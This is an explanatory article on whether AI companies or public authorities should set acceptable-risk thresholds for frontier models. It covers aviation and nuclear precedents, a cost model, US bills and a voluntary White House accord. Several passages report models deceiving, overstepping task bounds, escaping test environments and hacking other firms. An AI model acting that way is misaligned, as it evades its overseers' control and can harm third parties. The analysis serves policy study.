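# Industry-led standard setting for AI risk and its conflict of interest

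## What a risk threshold is and who sets one for AI

In industry-led standard setting, the firms that must meet a standard write it themselves or control the body that does. AI companies use it to decide how much risk a new model may pose to the public. This question mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

OpenAI, for example, grades its models against its own Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first to be graded "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI had paused the model a month before the release because it triggered safety protocols, as Fadilpašić reported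 in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). The released version was limited to selected organisations and defensive work, and OpenAI planned to add stronger functions in stages through a programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

Those restrictions may well have been sensible, and a model that finds flaws for defenders can prevent attacks as well as enable them. There was still some chance that somebody would get round the limits, and OpenAI judged that chance small enough. The people who would be harmed, such as patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker had locked, had no part in that judgement, and most of them are not OpenAI's customers. Critics compare the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, because the company judging the risk is also the one that gains most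 from a lenient judgement.

Companies do not always take the gamble. Later the same month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored poorly on tests of whether it behaved as its developers intended. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep the bounds of a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it, an objection that would hold even if every such decision turned out well.

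### Risk, estimates and thresholds

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A risk estimate is a measurement or judgement of how much risk exists. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm, and the estimate must be below it. For example, analysts might estimate a 1 in 50,000 chance per year that a model helps somebody kill a thousand people. The threshold determines whether the company may go ahead at that level of risk.

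An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The locked hospital computers would be a harmful externality, and a hospital would receive a beneficial one if a defender used the same model to repair its software. The main argument against letting firms set the limit is that a firm that does not pay for the harm has a reason to tolerate more of it than the public would.

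Aviation regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure in an airliner be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which guides manufacturers on meeting the rule, defines such terms as average probabilities per flight hour.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people aboard | Allowed probability per flight-hour, roughly |
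|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion or less |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an objective for all systems together of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year and only just meeting the limit, would then suffer any given failure about once in 330 years, and some failure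 among the 100 about once every three years.

The figure is non-binding guidance. The FAA will accept a calculated result up to about three times higher as "on the order of" one in a billion. Meeting the figure is also not enough, because the underlying rule separately forbids designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives two figures for the yearly chance that an accident anywhere on a nuclear site kills a given person off the site. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and inspectors need not seek further improvements below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Operators have this legal duty even below the lower figure. The total risk of accidents that kill 100 or more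 people should stay under 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally under 1 in 10 million.

These numbers have no legal status, though people often call them limits. Inspectors use them to judge where to press an operator. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, keeps the figures but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level" and warns against reading it as a target.

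Anyone applying such figures to AI needs to keep their units. Without units, one in a billion looks a hundred thousand times stricter than 1 in 10,000. But at one accident per 10 million flight hours, a person who flies 100 hours a year has about a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being in such an accident, which lies between ONR's two figures.

The British numbers originated in a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the inquiry, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. The Health and Safety Executive (1988) did so, and ONR's framework still builds on that document. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level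 of risk in the other four, weighing benefits against harms, while AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

### Three decisions inside one

Approving a dangerous technology involves three decisions that are easy to confuse. Setting the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, determining the actual level is a measurement, and choosing safeguards to reduce it is engineering.

Dunster, in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*, wrote that risk assessment yields numbers for probabilities and consequences and "contains no element of social or economic judgment". Deciding what level of risk is acceptable does require such judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports on a meeting of nuclear, aviation and AI specialists that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the AI Action Summit. The participants agreed that thresholds answer the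 question of how safe is safe enough and are therefore full of value judgements. They also thought that a precise probability tends to hide this.

A surgeon may know better than anyone that an operation kills 2 patients in 100, and that a different technique would reduce that to 1. But the patient decides whether to run a 1 per cent risk of death for the chance to walk without pain, because the patient bears the risk and knows what walking without pain is worth. AI engineers are in the surgeon's position. They may be the best people to estimate whether a model can help an attacker, and to build the filter that prevents it, but this gives them no special standing to decide how much danger strangers should accept. Unlike a surgeon, a company cannot ask everyone it might harm, so somebody has to decide on their behalf, and the dispute is about who that should be.

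In aviation, the regulator sets the risk limit, and industry contributes expertise throughout the process. Broadly, the FAA publishes the one-in-a-billion figure, and manufacturers do the calculations to show that their designs meet it. The FAA accepts safety assessment methods published by SAE International, an engineering association, as valid for this purpose.

In practice, the line is less clear than Dunster made it. Estimates of rare disasters are based on little data, so the choice between a cautious assumption and an optimistic one can determine whether an estimate falls within the limit. ONR warns its inspectors against arguments over whether a refined calculation might lower a number just enough to meet a target, and tells them to take a pessimistic view where a case only just passes. A public authority that sets the limit but accepts the firm's own estimate without checking it leaves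 much of the decision to the firm.

### Capability thresholds

Hardly anyone in AI uses risk thresholds like those in aviation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that risk thresholds give the most direct link between risk and its effect on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement". The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, so it has an interest in the answer, but its reasons are legitimate. A general-purpose model has many uses, good and bad, and nobody has decades of accident records for calculating the risk. Some participants at the summit meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That reply has some force, though a frontier model has far more uses than a reactor.

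Companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company says it must add safeguards or stop. The "Critical" grade that Astra reached is an example. Some writers include the safeguards in the definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this method a proxy because it uses a model's abilities in place of a stated likelihood and severity of harm.

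Setting a capability threshold still involves a value judgement about how much risk to accept. If a company promises extra protection once a model gives a novice real help with a weapon, it has accepted whatever risk a slightly weaker model poses, without saying how large that risk is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats one company's capability thresholds as implicit risk tolerances, and criticises the company's promises to keep risk "appropriate" or "acceptable" as vague and discretionary. Outsiders can check whether a model passed a test, but an unwritten limit on risk is much harder to check or dispute.

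### How industry sets levels for AI

Industry can set a risk threshold in three ways. The most common is through a company's own framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, lists catastrophic outcomes involving chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. If a model would substantially contribute to one of these outcomes, Meta says it would proceed with it once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. Meta consults outside experts where it decides that doing so is "appropriate".

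Companies can also work through a joint industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) sets out two thresholds, applied in order. The first marks the ability that could enable extreme harm, and the second marks whether the safeguards are good enough for training or deployment to continue. For the second, developers may compare the model with a fixed historical standard or look at marginal risk, which is the difference the model makes relative to a chosen baseline. Choosing that baseline is also a decision about how much risk to accept. The Forum is not a self-regulatory organisation, which is a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision.

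The remaining route is a formal committee in a standards body, a usually private organisation whose members agree on technical or safety requirements. The international bodies ISO and IEC have published a standard on AI risk management this way. European committees are writing harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and firms that follow them are presumed to comply with EU law. Committee work is slower and more open than a company's internal process, but companies can still supply much of the expertise.

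In late 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged companies to specify risk thresholds in advance and to prepare to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. The present arrangement began at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies initially pledged to do this, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework saying when severe risks, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable", and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep risks below that point. The companies would define the thresholds, taking input from trusted parties including their home governments "as appropriate", according to the UK government announcement.

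Twenty-seven nations also agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies then published their own policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve, most of which set limits on capabilities.

Experts were unhappy with company-only control from early on. In the autumn after the Seoul summit, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all. Letting companies set them for now and governments later scored −1.03. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process scored 1.54,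 the second highest. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private business, so the survey is not a poll of AI developers. By the surgeon argument, a panel of experts also has no special authority over a value judgement.

The same specialists did not want governments alone to set the thresholds, a proposal that scored −0.42. They generally preferred that several groups set them together. Participants in a parallel public consultation also wanted a wide range of people involved, partly to guard against capture, in which a rule-making body is steered towards the interests of those it is meant to govern.

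## The case that public authorities should set the level

Norway requires offshore oil companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under its petroleum regulations, the operator of an oil field must set risk acceptance criteria for major accidents and for the environment. A risk threshold is one kind of criterion. For instance, an operator might decide that the chance of a major blowout must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Companies treat the criteria as absolute, so an operator that does not meet its own criteria has to add safety measures.

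Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, argue against the Norwegian rule that operators set their own risk acceptance criteria. The rule follows from the internal control principle, under which the operator is fully responsible for identifying and controlling hazards. That principle is sensible for measurement and engineering, because the operator runs the platform and knows its equipment. But the rule also lets the operator decide how much danger to leave in place, which is a value judgement.

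Abrahamsen and Aven based their discussion on expected utility theory, the usual economic account of choice under risk. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it would be. An option's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, and that total depends on whose gains and losses are counted.

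In a hypothetical example, an operator could spend $30 million on a second safety valve, which would cut the chance of a blowout over the field's life from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A blowout would do $50 billion of damage, of which the operator would pay $10 billion and fishing towns and other outsiders would bear the rest. The valve would be worth buying because it would prevent $45 million of expected damage, but only $9 million of that would fall on the operator. An operator that counted only its own losses would not buy the valve, and would write a criterion that the platform already met without it.

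Abrahamsen and Aven concluded that criteria set by industry "would not in general serve the interest of the society as a whole". If a country uses such criteria at all, the authorities should set them, as they do in Britain and in many other countries and industries.

The "if" matters because expected utility theory does not require a fixed limit. A decision-maker can instead weigh each safety measure on its own costs and benefits. Under a fixed limit, a company may have to buy a measure that costs more than it is worth, or may be allowed to skip a cheap one once it meets the limit. British nuclear operators avoid the second problem because they must keep reducing risk, where reasonably practicable, even below the regulator's figures. The words "in general" also allow for cases in which the operator's interests and the public's agree.

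This argument is about incentives and does not establish that Norwegian operators chose lax criteria. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has since commissioned a series of reports reviewing the arrangement. The latest compared four approaches, ranging from a function-based regime, which states the result a company must achieve and leaves the method open, to more extensive regulatory requirements. It found advantages and disadvantages in all four.

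### The argument applied to AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied this conclusion to AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which is separate from the summit report of the same name. Citing Abrahamsen and Aven, they wrote that regulators generally have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies to define thresholds that are good for society, particularly where a company's activities may cause externalities, such as the public safety and security risks of frontier AI.

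Legitimacy and incentives are separate reasons for public authorities to set the acceptable level of risk. Even a company with excellent incentives would lack the standing to decide how much risk strangers should bear. A public authority has a better claim to make that decision, and it can consult the people affected, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on its safety goals for reactors.

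By the time a company has a risk estimate for a new model, it has already paid for training and has a strong incentive to argue that the estimate is acceptable, whatever it is. A limit fixed in advance makes this harder, but a company can usually rewrite a limit it set itself. That is one reason to want an outsider to set the limit.

A company that cannot change a risk threshold still has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate, and AI risk estimates involve enough subjective judgement that a convenient one can look credible. The specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed shared this worry, and thought companies might underestimate risks unintentionally as well as deliberately. They agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them.

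Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' risk estimates or set rules for producing them. For example, a company could have to split the risk of a biological attack into stages, from the first idea through acquiring the agent to releasing it, and have a different assessor estimate each one. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate.

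Public authorities also have information that companies lack. A company knows what its model can do and how customers use it, but intelligence agencies know more about who wants to attack, how capable they are and where society is vulnerable. Estimating the probability of an attack requires both kinds of information, so a company working alone would have trouble doing it even with the best intentions.

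A regulator that sets a risk threshold does not have to tell engineers which safeguards to build, which partly answers the common objection that officials do not understand AI well enough to regulate it. The company can choose how to get below the limit, and it gains from finding a cheaper way. The regulator still needs enough expertise to judge whether the company's risk estimate is sound, and may have to produce its own.

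Choosing the acceptable level of risk is hard because an authority has to decide how much harm to accept in return for a benefit, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and whether to err towards too much caution or too little. Few regulators seem to have worked through these questions systematically. Koessler and colleagues found that most had reviewed and copied thresholds from other industries or countries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Different benefits may explain some of this 100,000-fold difference, but probably not all of it. The case for public authorities is therefore stronger on their right to set the level than on their ability to set it well.

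Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally define risk thresholds, but that companies should not wait for them to do so. For now, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to settle a decision by themselves. They expect regulators' thresholds to eventually inform decisions directly.

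### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how far a private choice can depart from the public one. All the figures are invented.

Suppose a company can make an accident as unlikely as it likes, at a price. Reaching an accident probability of p costs k/p, so halving the probability doubles the cost. This cost of caution includes testing and safeguards, and also whatever people lose because a useful model arrives later or does less. An accident costs H, which makes the expected harm p × H. Society as a whole would want the lowest total:

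total expected cost = k/p + pH

The decider may bear only part of each. Let b be the share of the cost of caution that the decider bears, and s the share of the harm. The decider then looks for the lowest value of bk/p + spH. Allowing a slightly higher p saves money on caution at a rate of bk/p² and adds expected harm to the decider at a rate of sH. The decider stops where the two rates are equal, which gives:

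p = √(bk / sH)

Society bears the full cost of both caution and harm, so b and s are both 1. If k is $1,000 and H is $100 billion, the best accident probability is 1 in 10,000. At that level, caution costs $10 million and the expected harm is another $10 million.

If an industry body chooses the level for all its members, together they bear the full cost of caution but only 1 per cent of the harm, because the other 99 per cent falls on people outside the industry. The body therefore picks 1 in 1,000, without anyone having to lie or miscalculate. This reduces the cost of caution to $1 million but raises the expected harm to $100 million. Compared with the public level, it saves the industry $8.1 million and costs everyone else $89.1 million.

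A firm that delays a model alone also loses some customers to rivals. Those lost sales are a cost to the firm but mostly not to society, because the customers still get a model. The firm's cost of caution can therefore exceed the whole social cost, which makes b greater than 1. If every dollar of caution costs the firm another three dollars in lost sales, b is 4 and the firm picks 1 in 500.

| Who decides | b | s | Accident probability | Cost of caution to society | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
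|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Industry body | 1 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $100 million | $101 million |
| Lone firm that fears rivals | 4 | 1% | 1 in 500 | $0.5 million | $200 million | $200.5 million |

A joint body's rule binds every member, so no firm loses sales by being careful, and the accident probability is half what a lone firm would choose. But the rule does not account for harm outside the industry, so the probability is still ten times the public level.

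Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Competition can also distort risk estimates. If each company measures only the danger its model adds to that of its competitors' models, including those it expects them to release, they can all behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. Koessler and colleagues give this as a reason to define clearly the baseline against which added risk is measured.

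The industry body's choice equals the public level multiplied by √(b/s), and the square root reduces the effect of a mismatch between b and s. With b at 1, the body would have to bear a quarter of the harm to come within a factor of two of the public level. It would then pick 1 in 5,000, at a total expected cost of $25 million. Legal liability and damage to reputation can both raise s, but going from 1 per cent to 25 per cent would be a large increase.

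### When the benefits also fall on outsiders

The industry has a good reply to this calculation. Outsiders share in the benefits of AI as well as the harms. If a company holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, it loses some revenue, while patients may lose years of life. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The cost of caution should include such losses, and the company bears very little of them, so b may be far below 1.

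Suppose the firm still bears 1 per cent of the harm, but only a quarter of 1 per cent of the cost of caution. It then picks a risk of 1 in 20,000, half the level the public would want. The expected harm falls to $5 million, but caution costs $20 million, mostly in benefits that other people never receive. The total is again $25 million, $5 million more than at the level the public would want. Excessive risk adds the same amount when the industry body bears a quarter of the harm.

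So the private and public levels match when b = s, even if both shares are below 1. A firm that bears 1 per cent of the harm and 1 per cent of the cost of caution picks 1 in 10,000, just as society would, because the two shares cancel. A firm is too lax when b is greater than s and too cautious when b is smaller. Whether companies tolerate too much risk therefore depends on both shares, and an externality on the harm side is not enough to prove that they do.

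Competition among frontier AI companies often means that a delay hurts the developer more than the public. When several companies offer similar models, the public loses little if one is delayed because the others provide nearly the same benefits, but the delayed company may lose a great deal. This argument is weaker for a model that nobody else can match, or for uses such as basic science, where most of the value never reaches the developer. When maritime regulators once had to quantify how much benefit justifies a given risk of death, they estimated the benefits from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method would miss much of AI's value, including fundamental scientific advances.

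The reply also supports industry control less than it first appears to. A public limit set at the right level doesn't affect firms that are too cautious, because they are already below it, and it restrains firms that are too lax. A public limit does harm when the authority overlooks the benefits and sets it too strictly, which is a reason to require the authority to count them. The condition b = s applies to governments too, since a country that hosts AI companies may collect much of the profit while much of the harm falls abroad.

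### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats k, H and p as known, but for frontier AI, experts may disagree about the probabilities or even about what could go wrong. This deep uncertainty makes a conflict of interest harder to detect.

Suppose some experts think an accident would cost $10 billion and others think $1 trillion. The best accident probability for society is about 1 in 3,200 at the lower cost and about 1 in 32,000 at the higher one. This gap is as wide as the one between the probabilities that the public and the industry body would choose. A company could therefore pick the lower cost in good faith, because it found the arguments for it more persuasive, and still settle on the accident probability it would have chosen out of self-interest.

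Planning for too low a figure is the more expensive mistake. If the company plans for $10 billion and the true figure is $1 trillion, the total expected cost is about $256 million higher than necessary. If it plans for $1 trillion and the true figure is $10 billion, the excess is about $26 million. If the two figures are equally likely, the choice with the lowest expected cost is about 1 in 22,000, much nearer the strict end. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, but it assumes that people can agree on the odds, which they may not under deep uncertainty.

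A money value for H is misleading when harm is irreversible, because paying it would not put things right. Nobody can compensate the dead, and a society that has lost control of a dangerous system may not get to try again. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where harm is more serious and less reversible. Some regulators also set disproportionately stricter limits for larger accidents. The Dutch limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for a nuclear accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be a hundred times rarer, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would require it to be ten times rarer.

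Adding up total cost also ignores who bears it. A level that is best for society on average could put most of the danger on a few people who receive none of the benefit. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. The calculation leaves out the option of not building the system, which would be the right choice if even the lowest total cost exceeded the benefit.

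The calculation gives society's preferred level, but a real authority might not choose it, since officials can also be badly informed or face pressure from the firms they regulate. The calculation is still a reason to leave the decision to someone who weighs everyone's losses, which in principle is the job of public authorities and not of companies.

### Who holds this position now

By late 2026, at least one leading AI company supported the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for US legislation, covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and the pace of frontier development as a whole. Amodei called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

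Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would check whether the company's safety practices worked as described. Government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined administrative process. Of these measures, this power bears most directly on who sets the level.

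That phrase specifies no likelihood or severity, so an agency would still have to decide what "unacceptable" meant, either case by case or through a published threshold. But the agency would make that decision, and the company would have to persuade it.

The speed limit would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones during a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the legal version would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. One would expect roughly this difference from a firm acting alone, because Anthropic loses ground to its rivals by waiting when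 they don't, and a law that bound all of them would remove much of that disadvantage. A company might also want to try a short wait before a long one.

Amodei wants federal law to mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and opposes any weakening of existing liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but doubted that Anthropic's idea of good practice was anywhere near adequate. Amodei has long hoped that companies would compete on safety, which his essay calls a "race to the top". In the calculation, caution that attracts recruits and customers lowers b. Amodei still asks for legislation, because progress has become so fast.

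Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason for doubt. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's essay, which came out about six weeks after the leak, is better evidence of what he now says should happen than of what Anthropic will press for when lawmakers negotiate the text.

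Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, accepts that government power to block models has "many huge problems" and will unavoidably involve contested judgement calls. Lifland still thinks it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities for the public. This is close to Abrahamsen and Aven's conclusion, and it does not depend on a high opinion of government. Lifland would go further than Amodei and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international slowdown.

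Three AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who does the testing and how much the government decides beforehand.

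| Proposal | Who would test the models | What government could decide |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse an advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

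The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in having the government, rather than companies, set the level. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before internal use and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, could also require companies to stay within limits on capability growth and to maintain a given amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

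Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released the outline of the act on 19 November. "No industry gets to police itself", Jacobs said in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other firms. Maloy put more weight on clear rules and outside checks on the companies' work. Someone could accept Maloy's argument without believing that government should choose the acceptable level of risk.

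Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would set up a licensing system under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) pointed to social media and foreign interference online as areas where Congress had left technology companies to regulate themselves and had failed.

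Of the current proposals, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to companies. It sets no binding federal standards, so a company's own threshold would presumably stand until the government blocked a particular model. The original version, which Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, would have set uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could set a stricter level than the federal government.

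When the powers take effect may matter as much as what they are. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Until then, companies would continue to set their own levels, except where those orders or any state rules applied.

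## The case that industry should set the level

President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety and wants companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

The Biden administration also collected such pledges, but as a first step towards rules. In 2023, it obtained safety commitments from eight companies, including Nvidia, which also signed the 2026 Accord. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them "an important bridge to government action". The declaration from a later international AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary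 measures". The news site MeriTalk found this framing in line with the Trump administration's positions.

Defenders of industry-led standards argue that companies know their models best and that legislation cannot keep up with the technology. They also argue that companies follow rules they wrote themselves, and that an unsafe product would destroy the trust their sales depend on.

### The White House Accord

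The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Zuckerberg said the company leaders drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

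The text fits on one page and sets out four layers of controls and audits. It originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What it involves | Date |
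|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeping them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
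| Independent board committee | Receiving reports from the teams and auditors, and making sure that somebody fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the clause on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

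A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to police one another. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Those agencies can pursue people who commit crimes with a model, but they have no role in enforcing a company's pledge.

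Some signatories presented the Accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it only a start, and two months later he asked for legislation. The Accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Sacks also thought the Accord was better than an international agreement, which he did not expect to happen.

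In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the pledge a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though it left questions unanswered. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute also welcomed the pledge but said it lacked independence, since the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, asked, "What other trillion-dollar industry marks its own homework?" Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reported both Graylin's and Walsh's comments.

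### Whose standards, and what level of risk

All six companies accepted the same four layers, but each decides what its own controls must achieve. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The first layer concerns a company's controls over "its models", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The White House's December statement refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

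The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a common standard in time, but the January deadline does not require one.

Neither the Accord nor the December commitments set an acceptable likelihood or severity of harm. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the words quoted by Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to stop 90 per cent of expert attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works. The auditor's task does not include judging whether the public should accept the other 10 per cent.

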